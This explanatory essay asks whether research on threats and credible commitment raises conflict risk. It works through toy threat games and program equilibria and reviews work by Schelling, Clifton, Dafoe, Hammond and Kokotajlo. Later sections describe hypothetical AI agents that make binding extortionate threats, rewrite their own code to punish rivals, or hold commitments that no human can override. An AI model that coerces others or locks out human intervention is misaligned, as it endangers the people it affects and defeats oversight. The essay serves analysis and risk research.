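# Can research on threats and cooperation failures increase the risk of conflict?

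## What is the worry about studying threats?

Economists, political scientists and, more recently, AI safety researchers study how threats work and why bargaining breaks down. Many do so to prevent war, extortion and other harmful conflict. Some have asked whether the work could also make such conflict more likely.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) briefly describes two ways the research it proposes could do harm. It is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies, among other things, how to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton writes that insights about credible commitment might "increase rather than decrease the efficacy and likelihood of compellent threats". He also writes that people who naively apply idealised models of rationality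 might do more harm than good, a criticism he traces to accounts of Cold War strategy such as Fred Kaplan's. He does not estimate how likely either harm is, and he treats the dangers of the research as a research question in its own right.

### The terms

A cooperation failure is an outcome that leaves all parties worse off than another they could have reached. For example, when two neighbours each spend $10,000 on lawyers over a strip of land worth $5,000, both end up poorer than they would have been under any division of the strip. War is a cooperation failure on a larger scale. An executed threat, one carried out because the target refused, is also a cooperation failure, since the threatener usually gives up something to inflict the harm and may face retaliation or prosecution afterwards.

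In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which aim to stop the target from doing something, from compellent threats, which aim to make the target do something, such as pay or withdraw. Extortion is a kind of compellent threat. Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, a primer for military officers, gives a sign advertising a burglar alarm as an everyday example of deterrence. A parent who keeps a teenager's phone until the homework is done is using a compellent threat. Compellence is harder than deterrence, partly because the target has to give in visibly, which is humiliating. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. If poor technique is what holds threateners back, better technique could raise that rate considerably.

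Threats often fail because they are not credible. Suppose a threatener demands money and the target refuses. Carrying out the threat would now leave the threatener worse off and could not change the refusal. A target who sees this in advance will refuse, and a threatener who expects that refusal will not make the threat. This reasoning no longer holds if the threatener can make a credible commitment, which is a stated course of action that others have reason to believe the speaker will follow, even if it leaves the speaker worse off. A commitment device is anything that prevents or penalises going back on the commitment.

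Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates such a device with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would walk away from any higher price, and he can prove this to the seller. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

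### Why rational parties fight

Commitment is also part of the standard explanations of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two rational parties would fight when fighting harms both. Suppose they dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both would do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Fearon gives three reasons they might still fail to agree on one. The first is private information, which each side has a motive to misstate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe a bare claim of strength, and proving it might have revealed Japan's war plans. The second is inability to commit. Two gunslingers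 may both prefer peace to a gunfight, yet neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. The third is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this reason less compelling, because parties can usually offer compensation or draw lots.

So the ability that would let the gunslingers keep a truce would also let an extortionist enforce a demand. Human institutions have partly managed to support cooperative commitments without also supporting threats. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade, while the law typically does not let people make a threat credible by publicly asking to be jailed if they fail to carry it out. Researchers have no such safeguard for AI systems. Unless someone builds one, a method that lets one AI system prove its promises to another would also let it prove its threats.

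### What "conflict risk" can mean

Research on threats could lead to more threats, more concessions to threateners, or more threats being carried out. One of these can increase without the others. A threatener whose threat succeeds has no need to carry it out, which is why Schelling observed that the more certain it is that a threat would be carried out if the target refused, the less likely it is to be carried out.

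A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. The payoffs come from one of Clifton's threat games. If the target gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threat is carried out, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The numbers of threats are invented.

| | Threats made | Concessions | Executed threats | Loss to targets | Loss to both sides combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
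| Weak commitment | 10 | 5 | 5 | 75 | 60 |
| Strong commitment | 20 | 18 | 2 | 110 | 24 |

Threats double and executed threats fall by more than half. Targets are worse off, although the two sides together lose less. Someone who mainly fears war would welcome the change, unlike someone who expects to be a target. Clifton's sentence about "efficacy and likelihood" concerns the first two columns and does not address the third.

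The third column could also rise. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post and are bound by any offer they sign. If their letters cross, each has committed to a price that the other can no longer accept, so the sale fails. Similarly, if two parties can bind themselves to threats and both do so before hearing from the other, both have to carry out their threats.

### How a true finding could help a threatener

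For the worry about commitment to come true, several things have to happen in a row:

1. Researchers publish a finding about what makes threats credible.
2. Someone who would like to threaten others learns of it.
3. The finding adds to what that person could already do.
4. The person then threatens more often, or to greater effect.
5. Targets do not adapt enough to offset this.

This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. The harm occurs only if all five links in the chain hold. If each were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. That would be fairly reassuring for a single reader, but publication reaches many readers and is hard to undo, and one capable person may be enough to do a lot of damage.

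For most findings, the worry depends on whether they tell potential threateners anything new. Loan sharks, for example, already know that a reputation for violence helps them collect debts. The answer is less clear when the commitment device is new. Clifton thinks that advanced AI systems may be relatively transparent to one another, able to modify themselves, and able to build sophisticated commitment devices. Nobody has long experience of making threats by such means, so a threatener could learn something from a paper on how to do it that instinct would not provide. The same paper might also explain how to make a peace agreement binding, which is why researchers want to write it.

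### How a wrong model could mislead an adviser

Another worry is that an adviser will trust an idealised rational model, which assumes that every party has consistent preferences, reasons without error and expects the same of the others. If the opponent does not behave as modelled, the adviser's client may make a threat that someone with a better model would have advised against. The opponent then refuses, and the client has to choose between backing down and carrying out the threat.

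The house sale already shows the problem, since Schelling remarks in passing that the bet works unless the seller is enraged and withholds the house out of spite. Such spite is not rare. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder would take any positive offer, but Clifton notes that people typically refuse unfair ones. States behave similarly. In a passage that Biddle quotes, Downes argues that coercers tend to underestimate how much a target cares about its reputation, and so offer too little to make submission bearable.

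The people who built the models already knew this. Schelling (1960) warned in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a theory of rational strategy might turn out to be "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature", and that readers would have to use judgement. Critics doubt that enough readers did. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) treats Schelling's writing on bargaining as typical of an American habit of substituting technical fixes and military force for political insight. But this criticism is aimed at a whole style of policy. To show that a model did harm, one would have to find a decision that it made worse.

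One would also have to know what the adviser would have done without the naive model. The alternative is sometimes a better model and sometimes a hunch, and an adviser with a bad hunch can recommend the same threat just as confidently.

The two worries call for different remedies. The worry about commitment is that the research is right but the wrong people will use it, so keeping a finding quiet might help. The worry about models is that the research is wrong about the people someone applies it to. Secrecy could make that problem worse, because advisers would hear less about where the models fail. Both worries could be justified at once, for instance if the models describe well-designed AI systems accurately but angry humans badly.

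### The case against both worries

People made threats long before anyone studied them. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he got the idea of commitment in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory. He then saw his ideas at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, before he wrote them down. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he reports at second hand that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them hard to threaten and good at threatening others. If people with no training do this by instinct, a published theory may add little.

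Schelling suggests that sophistication sometimes suppresses sound intuitions, and that an explicit theory may restore them. If so, the readers with most to gain are educated people in large organisations, who can also do more harm than most. The preface to the 1980 edition describes one such reader, John Strachey, a former British defence minister, who told Schelling how much the book had done for his thinking. Strachey had learned from it that a conflict can contain a common interest as part of its own structure, so that both sides may gain by avoiding some outcomes. This is only one anecdote, and Schelling himself reports it, but it shows an experienced man learning something new from the theory and drawing a peaceable lesson.

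Ignorance also does harm. Biddle argues that practitioners who do not know coercion theory systematically overestimate their chances of winning quickly and easily. In one of her examples, the United States tried to coerce North Vietnam, which eventually raised the sacrifice needed for victory beyond what the United States would accept. The example fits her argument, but it cannot show that officials who knew the theory would have chosen differently. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 does not add support, because the Russians lacked knowledge of Japan's army, which a treatise on bargaining would not have given them.

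Targets can read the same publications, and Schelling's 1956 essay contains advice for them too. Banks put time locks on their vaults, and some trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot comply. In his later book, Schelling explains the secret ballot the same way, since a voter who cannot prove how he voted is a poor target for intimidation. He also finds sense in an old English law that made it a grave offence to pay off pirates on the coast.

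The weakness of these defences is that a target has to put them in place, and make them known, before the threatener commits. Schelling points out that once a threatener has bound himself, it does the target no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives. Potential targets therefore have to prepare for threats that may never come, while a threatener can wait for a target who has not prepared.

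## How could knowledge about commitment change the number of threats?

Whether someone makes a threat depends largely on how likely they think the target is to refuse, and on how likely the target thinks they are to follow through. Knowledge about commitment can change both estimates, and a small game from Clifton's agenda shows how those changes affect threats.

### The threat game

The threatener first decides whether to make a demand. The target then gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. The payoffs are Clifton's, apart from the added assumption that neither side loses anything if the threatener backs down.

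| What happens | Target | Threatener | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener carries it out | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody has reason to believe an uncommitted threatener here, because after a refusal he would get −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by backing down. His threat fails game theorists' test of subgame perfection, which requires a plan to remain the player's best choice at every point in the game, including points nobody expects to reach. Clifton notes that this result applies to a single encounter between rational parties. Someone who threatens many targets in turn can carry out a few early threats to be believed later.

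A threatener who commits in advance no longer decides later whether to carry out the threat. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) contains a mild example, in which an informed party advises an uninformed one over two rounds. Their interests coincide in the second round, so the adviser would normally share what he knows then. But he does better by committing in advance to stay silent in that round unless the other party makes the choice he prefers in the first. Without the commitment, the threat would not be credible, because silence in the second round would hurt him too.

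The commitment does not have to be perfect. If the threatener follows through with probability *q*, the target loses 10*q* on average by refusing and 5 by giving in, so the target should give in when *q* is above 1/2. A finding that raised a threatener's credibility from 40 to 60 percent would therefore make this demand succeed, but a rise from 10 to 40 percent would not. A threatener with 40 percent credibility could still successfully demand 3, because the threshold is the size of the demand divided by the size of the harm.

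Extortionists need people to believe their promises as well as their threats. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what could go wrong when many AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. Suppose a target who pays still suffers the harm with probability *s*. The expected loss from paying is then 5 + 10*s*, and the target should pay only if *q* is greater than 1/2 + *s*. If victims think there is a 50% chance that their files will stay locked after they pay, paying is not worthwhile even if the threat is certain to be carried out. A method for making promises believable would therefore also help extortionists, even though it sounds less dangerous than a method for making threats believable.

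A threatener who has bound himself must carry out the threat whenever the target refuses. He gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if he has to carry out the threat. If targets refuse with probability *r*, his expected gain is 5(1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 5 − 7*r*. This is positive as long as *r* is below 5/7, or about 71 percent, so threats can be worth making even when two targets in three refuse. If he lost 20 by carrying out the threat, he would stop once one target in five refused.

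### When both sides learn

Targets can also commit in advance to refusing threats. Suppose each side decides whether to commit without seeing the other's decision. The threatener commits to a threat with probability *a*, and otherwise makes none. The target commits to refusing with probability *b*, and otherwise gives in to any threat. Both commit with probability *ab*, in which case the threat is carried out and the two sides together lose 12.

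The values of *a* and *b* below are invented. A value of 0.2 means that a party knows little about commitment, and 0.6 means that it has learned a lot.

| Who has learned | *a* | *b* | Executed threats per 100 encounters | Average loss to target | Average gain to threatener | Average joint loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Threateners only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 3.60 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
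| Targets only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | 1.60 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 4.80 | 0.48 | 4.32 |

When both sides learn, the joint loss rises ninefold. Even the threateners gain less than they did when neither side knew. They still make threats because each one gains them 0.8 on average, compared with zero for making no threat.

Targets who learn to refuse end up worse off (1.60 against 1.20) when threateners have learned nothing, because the commitment is secret. A threatener who doesn't know about it is not deterred, and the target loses 10 by refusing where it could have lost 5. Refusing helps only if it changes what threateners expect next time, and most of that benefit goes to other targets. Left to themselves, targets will therefore refuse too rarely, which gives some reason for the old English law against paying off pirates. Hammond and colleagues describe the same trade-off for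 a state that will not negotiate with terrorists: it may sacrifice some lives now and save more later through its reputation.

The joint loss rises as more targets refuse, until refusal is common enough to deter threats. With *a* held at 0.6, the loss is 1.44 when a fifth of targets refuse, 2.88 at two fifths, 4.32 at three fifths and 5.04 at seven tenths. Once threateners expect more than 5/7 of targets to refuse, they stop making threats, because threats would lose them money, and the joint loss drops to zero. A campaign that persuaded only half of all victims not to pay could therefore do more damage than no campaign.

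A higher refusal rate deters threats only if threateners notice it. If 80 percent of targets refuse but threateners still believe that 60 percent do, the threats continue and the joint loss reaches 5.76.

Real threateners would stop at different refusal rates. One who loses 5 by carrying out a threat gives up when half of his targets refuse, while one who loses only 0.5 continues until about 91 percent do. In a mixed population, each rise in refusal deters some threateners and leads those who remain to carry out more threats. Which effect is larger depends on how many threateners are close to giving up, and we can't learn that from the game.

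### When the target commits first

If the target commits before the threatener does and the threatener can see it, he makes no threat, because threatening would get him −2 and not threatening gets him 0. In the case where both sides have learned, if targets' commitments become visible, threateners approach only the 40 percent of targets who have not committed, and all of those give in. Executed threats fall from 36 per 100 encounters to none, and the average loss to targets falls from 4.80 to 1.20.

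That calculation assumes that a threatener who meets a protected target gives up. If he looks for an unprotected one instead, the 40 percent of targets without protection would each face 1.5 threats, up from 0.6. The average loss across all targets would be 3, still lower than 4.80, but the unprotected targets would not benefit.

Making commitments visible helps whoever commits first, and that may be the threatener. Clifton raises this as an open problem. A country that watches its rival closely may spot a doomsday device before it is finished, but openness also encourages countries to build such devices, because one that nobody can see is not worth building. The resulting rush to commit first is itself dangerous.

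A target's commitment to refuse threats may not deter them if the threatener observes it imperfectly. The abstract of Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. With threats, the target moves first by committing to refuse, and the reasoning is roughly as follows. If the threatener is already certain that the target has committed, he will dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error and make no threat. But then the target has no reason to go to the trouble of committing. Once the threatener realises this, he can no longer be certain that the target has committed.

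This is less alarming in practice, because real threateners are rarely certain beforehand and so have reason to pay attention to what they see. But an imperfect sign of commitment may still fail to deter them. Suppose one target in five has committed to refuse, and a threatener sees a sign that is right nine times out of ten. When the sign indicates a commitment, the chance that it is real is about 69 percent. This is just under the 5/7 needed to deter him, so he threatens anyway. If half of all targets had committed, the same sign would put the chance at 90 percent and he would leave them alone. A target's commitment therefore protects it better when many other targets have also committed.

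### Do gains in coercive skill cancel out?

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme for building AI systems that cooperate well. They accept that the ability to commit can be used for threats as well as promises, but they are still hopeful. They expect mutual gains in coercive capabilities to largely cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard end up about as evenly matched as before, while they argue that gains in cooperative ability add up.

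The threat game supports only part of this. When both sides learn, the threatener's average gain falls from 0.72 to 0.48, so he has not gained an advantage. But the joint loss rises from 0.48 to 4.32. Unlike chess players, who split one point however well they play, two parties skilled at commitment can destroy 12 units.

Dafoe and colleagues recognize this difficulty. They say that their argument is most true of coercive capabilities that merely transfer wealth. In the game, this means that every target gives in, so nothing is destroyed. If each party is also a threatener as often as it is a target, the transfers cancel out. With *a* at 0.6, each party loses 3 in one role and gains 3 in the other. But equal time in both roles is a strong condition. Gangs and shopkeepers do not take turns extorting each other, and the gang's gain does not compensate the shopkeeper for his loss.

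They make a weaker claim about destructive capabilities, that these will also often cancel out through deterrence. They write that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons appeared because leaders who have them have greatly moderated their aggression against each other. In this kind of deterrence, the threatener can see that the target will not give in. Nuclear powers are few and watch each other constantly, but a ransomware gang usually cannot see which of a thousand firms has resolved not to pay, so it is more like the threatener who commits without knowing how the target will respond. The nuclear record is also a single history, so it is hard to tell whether restraint or luck prevented more destruction.

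The cancelling argument is one of three that Dafoe and colleagues give for a broader hypothesis, that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to leave people better off overall. The second is that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, so harm can come only from side effects. The third is that larger cooperative units have historically tended to win out over smaller parasitic ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states. This historical argument seems the weakest, because larger units can win out without leaving the people involved better off. States also grew by conquest, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions.

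The hypothesis could still be right even if coercive gains do not cancel. In the game, learning on both sides adds 3.84 to the joint loss from each encounter with a potential threatener. If the same knowledge lets people make binding agreements that are each worth 1 to the parties together, four extra agreements per encounter would offset this. Most firms sign contracts far more often than they receive ransom demands. This calculation changes if a few of the threats are catastrophic, and the people who gain from the contracts may not be those who are threatened. Dafoe and colleagues leave the question open, and say that the answer will depend on the social context and on which kind of competence increases.

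### What commitment theory proves

Dafoe and colleagues also wonder whether commitments that involve several parties, such as contracts, favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. Theory on conditional commitments, in which one party's commitment depends on the other's, bears on this question. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea back to Schelling's 1956 essay, which discussed using it to make threats. Later theorists mostly applied it to cooperation.

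*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual aggression. In Clifton's version of that game, each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that spouse gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each spouse can hire a lawyer who is either flexible or tough. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle. If one then switches to a tough lawyer, the other's lawyer becomes aggressive too, and the spouse who switched gets −2 instead of −1, so neither has a reason to switch.

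In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz did the same with software. The players submit programs that can read each other's source code before they act. His program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting anything else. This is called a program equilibrium.

These examples are cooperative, but the general theorem covers fair and unfair outcomes alike. Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can support any feasible and individually rational outcome of a two-player game. An outcome is feasible if some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other side did its worst. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs that randomise independently.

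In the threat game, the worst the threatener can do to the target is threaten, and the target's best reply is to give in, so the target's floor is −5. The threatener's floor is 0. The theorem therefore covers the peaceful outcome, where both get 0, and successful extortion, where the target loses 5 to the threatener. It also covers mixtures of outcomes, such as one where the threatener makes no threat 40 percent of the time, the target gives in 40 percent of the time, and the threatener carries out a threat the remaining 20 percent. The target then averages −4 and the threatener 1.6, both above their floors.

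Making commitments conditional on each other does not by itself make them harmless. Even the prisoner's dilemma has an extortionate equilibrium, in which one player submits a program that cooperates 60 percent of the time if the other player's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. The other player averages −1.8 by always cooperating, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection. The first player averages −0.6, which is better than he would get from mutual cooperation.

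Conditional commitments can also harm people who are not parties to them. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. They cite earlier work showing that such promises can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price, at customers' expense.

A theorem about what is possible doesn't show how often it will happen. Kalai and colleagues say that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) also observes that work on program games has concentrated on equilibria, where the players' choices fit together, and has neglected failures to coordinate on one. This is a serious gap for threats because the threat game has two stable outcomes, one in which the target always gives in and one in which it always refuses. If the threatener acts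 as though the target will give in, but the target refuses, the payoffs are −10 and −2.

Clifton sketches one way around this. Each party commits to carry out its threat only if the other rejects a particular division of the prize, one that leaves both better off than they would expect to be after an uncoordinated contest. If both choose the same division, neither has to carry out its threat. Clifton concedes that the scheme fails if the parties calculate a fair division differently, but he thinks a commitment to a fuller bargaining procedure might be more robust. More knowledge about commitment could therefore lead to fewer executed threats in this case.

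Tennenholtz's program is brittle in a similar way. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if two groups write slightly different versions of it, the versions will defect against each other even though both groups wanted to cooperate. They study programs that respond to how an opponent behaves rather than how its code is written. The simplest of these cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs start a chain of nested simulations, which ends when one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. If the probability of that is 5 percent at each step, the chain averages 19 simulations.

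Cooper and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version, in which all the programs share a source of random numbers, can support every feasible outcome that leaves each player strictly above its floor. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support all of these outcomes. The approach should reduce accidental punishment, and it can handle programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks. In the threat game, however, the outcomes it can support include every payment from the target between 0 and 5. Better engineering makes the commitments more practical, but it does not determine how people will use them.

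Until recently, this work left out private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries on the brink of war over territory. One country's army may be strong or weak, and its rival does not know which. A strong country could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the rival could then attack, so it keeps them out. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little to satisfy a strong country, which then goes to war. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the same problem in markets for information, where a buyer wants to inspect the information before paying for it but has no need to pay once he has seen it. According to the paper, the problem is particularly acute among AI agents, which can exploit what they learn at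 scale.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a device that reveals private information only to a party whose own device meets the agreed terms. They prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome that leaves each party above its floor. This is a gain for peace, since private information is one of the standard explanations of war. But the remedy also relies on a threat. A party that submits a different device learns nothing, and the others punish it as severely as they can. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players build up commitments to pay each other step by step, and one proof likewise has the others switch to punishment if anyone departs from the plan. All these results rely partly on credible threats to sustain cooperation, so it would be hard to publish the cooperative part alone.

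### Commitment among AI agents

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". They expect developers to have good reasons to build it into AI agents. For example, an agent that can verifiably delete what it has learned may be more trustworthy than a person, who cannot forget on request. But they also expect the ability to make extortion easier. They suggest that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if the weapons' owners could back complicated demands with credible threats. They note that an agent could also commit itself to resist threats. These are forecasts from theory, and they say that agents that can make such commitments are not yet widespread.

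Their historical example is Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders had been incapacitated. It was both an effective deterrent and dangerous because it was hard to stop. Hammond and colleagues fear that AI will increase the temptation to hand such decisions to machines, because some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene. Letting a human override the machine may not be enough to prevent disaster. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it to be right.

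Such mistakes also weaken the threat, because targets have less reason to comply if the device sometimes strikes those who have complied. Victims likewise will not pay a hacker who keeps files locked after being paid.

Hammond and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, designing agents that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. In the threat game, if renegotiation or a human veto would stop more than half of all executions of the threat, *q* falls below 1/2 and the target no longer has to pay. If a country relied on the same kind of agent to deter an attack, potential attackers would discount its threats in the same way.

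## Can learning about threats harm the person who learns?

A threat works only on someone who receives it, understands it and is able to comply. A target who doesn't meet one of these conditions may be safer, even though people usually benefit from having more information and more options. If ignorance protects targets, researchers who explain threats to them could remove some of that protection.

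### When ignorance protects

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gives examples of how being unable to receive a threat, or to comply with it, can protect its target. A parent cannot quiet a child with a threat if the child is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspects that children sometimes know this. A criminal cannot tell a witness what to say in court if the police are holding the witness where he cannot receive messages. A kidnapper cannot get a ransom unless he can contact the victim's friends or relatives, so Schelling suggests a law, which he admits may be impractical, that would confine all of them as soon as a kidnapping occurred. A target can also make himself unable to pay, for instance by having his assets legally impounded or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques.

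His best example comes from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo plans to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him. Then the prisoner's sister arrives to plead for his life. Angelo wants to sleep with her, and when she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother unless she gives in. She would have been better off if Angelo had never found out who she was. The damage came from Angelo learning that she cared about the prisoner and was there to hear a threat, not from anything she learned herself.

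A group of motorists in a New York suburb handled this problem better. They carried membership cards that identified the holder as someone who would pay a bribe and keep quiet about it. A motorist showed his card only after a policeman had stopped him. Schelling notes that if the police could have recognised members on the road, they could have singled them out and demanded money.

Sometimes the target's own knowledge does matter. If a motorist plainly sees a policeman's signal and ignores it, the policeman has to give him a ticket. If the motorist never looks, the policeman may just think he is stupid and let him go. Not looking can help the motorist because the policeman can see where he is looking.

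The protection fails when the threatener cannot tell that his threat has not got through. Schelling discusses troops sent to put down a riot, who are harder to intimidate if they are strangers to the area or do not speak the language. He adds that they should look impassive and avoid eye contact. A rioter who wrongly thinks the troops understand him may make a threat and then have to carry it out. If threateners can't tell which targets their threats don't reach, the 5/7 threshold from the threat game applies to those targets just as it does to targets who refuse.

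Being unable to pay doesn't fully protect a person either. If a rich victim is carrying no money, a robber may take a hostage and wait for payment.

A target's ignorance is more convincing when it is genuine than when it is pretended, but as Schelling notes, no player can persuasively commit himself to forget what he has learned. Governments get around this by having a separate body hold the knowledge. For example, a statistical agency that wants honest answers about people's incomes promises not to share them with the tax office.

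### Why kidnap insurance is secret

Insurers who cover ransoms also worry about what threateners know. Their policies commonly require the customer to keep the cover secret, and companies often don't tell the employees they have insured. The political economist Anja Shortland studied this trade for her book *Kidnap* (2019). Kidnappers base their demands on what they think the hostage's family or employer can raise. Negotiators therefore increase their offers slowly and by ever smaller amounts, to convince the kidnappers that the money is running out. Kidnappers are much harder to convince if they know that an insurer will reimburse the ransom.

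An example with invented figures shows how secrecy about insurance can keep ransoms low. Suppose an uninsured family can raise $20,000, an insured one can raise $200,000, and a kidnapper gets nothing if he demands more than the family can raise. If one family in twenty has insurance and he cannot tell which, demanding $200,000 earns him $10,000 on average, while demanding $20,000 always earns him $20,000. He therefore asks every family for $20,000. If he could recognise the insured families, he would ask them for $200,000.

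Secrecy stops working here once more than one family in ten has insurance. The larger demand is then more profitable, so the kidnapper makes it to everyone, including families who cannot pay it. Those families cannot easily prove that they have no insurance, because policies are secret. Real kidnappers haggle, so too high a demand may delay the ransom by weeks rather than lose it entirely, and the hostage remains captive during that time.

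The evidence that disclosing kidnap insurance raises ransom demands is mostly indirect. Insurers lose money when ransoms rise, so their insistence on secrecy suggests they believe disclosure raises demands. But they have another reason for secrecy, since an employee who knew about the cover could stage his own kidnapping. A good test would compare similar insured hostages whose kidnappers did and did not know about the policy, but secrecy makes such cases hard to find. Comparing insured with uninsured hostages would be a weaker test, because people who buy insurance are usually richer and would face larger demands anyway.

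Insurance can also help a target resist threats, because, as Schelling observes, an insurance company has different incentives from its customer and may be better able to refuse. A family facing its only kidnapping wants the hostage back at almost any price, but an insurer expects to deal with more kidnappers, which gives it more reason to resist their demands.

### Learning too early or too late

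Learning can put an agent at a disadvantage in a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences, and do not care how their options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

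Clifton illustrates the race with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out his steering wheel where the other can see it wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. But if both do it at once, they crash. Suppose the chance is *c* that the second driver will throw out his wheel before he sees that the first has done so. On average, the first driver gets 1 − 11*c* if he throws out his own wheel. If he keeps it, he can still swerve, and he gets −*c*. He does better by throwing it out as long as *c* is below 10 percent.

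A driver can lower *c* by committing early, since the other driver then has less time to commit before the news reaches him. But the other driver can reason the same way. If each thinks the other has only a 5 percent chance of committing at the same moment, both throw their steering wheels out of the window and lose 10. If their estimates were accurate, each would commit about one time in ten, and they would crash in one encounter out of a hundred. Schelling had already noted that fear of simultaneous commitment discourages people from committing, but this fear helps only if they judge the risk about right.

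Kokotajlo argues that being first depends more on whether an agent commits before it learns of others' commitments than on clock time. An agent that learns of them too early, while its own options are still open, adapts to them and gets the worse deal, but one that learns too late has already bound itself to something it would have rejected with better information. The agents would collectively gain from thinking longer before they commit, but each has a reason to stop sooner.

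In his main example, two advanced AI systems think about game theory for a little while, and each then modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

These two rules can give very different results. Suppose the systems have 10 tonnes of fuel to divide, and one of them can store only 5. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so each gets 5 tonnes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the system with the small tank gets 3.33 tonnes and the other gets 6.67. If each system has committed to the rule that favours it, both think they are being fair, but their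 demands add up to 11.67 tonnes, more than the 10 available.

Kokotajlo has himself been tempted to commit early. When he first learned about "updatelessness", which roughly means sticking to the policy one would have chosen before learning one's situation, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself. An AI system that can rewrite its own code might be able to bind itself. He grants that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but expects lasting commitments to be much easier for AI systems. He says he is not certain the problem is big.

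In the post, Kokotajlo explains that the first to commit tends to win, which gives readers a new reason to hurry. He also explains that hurrying can lead to a crash, which gives them a reason to slow down. The post's effect therefore depends partly on which lesson a reader takes away.

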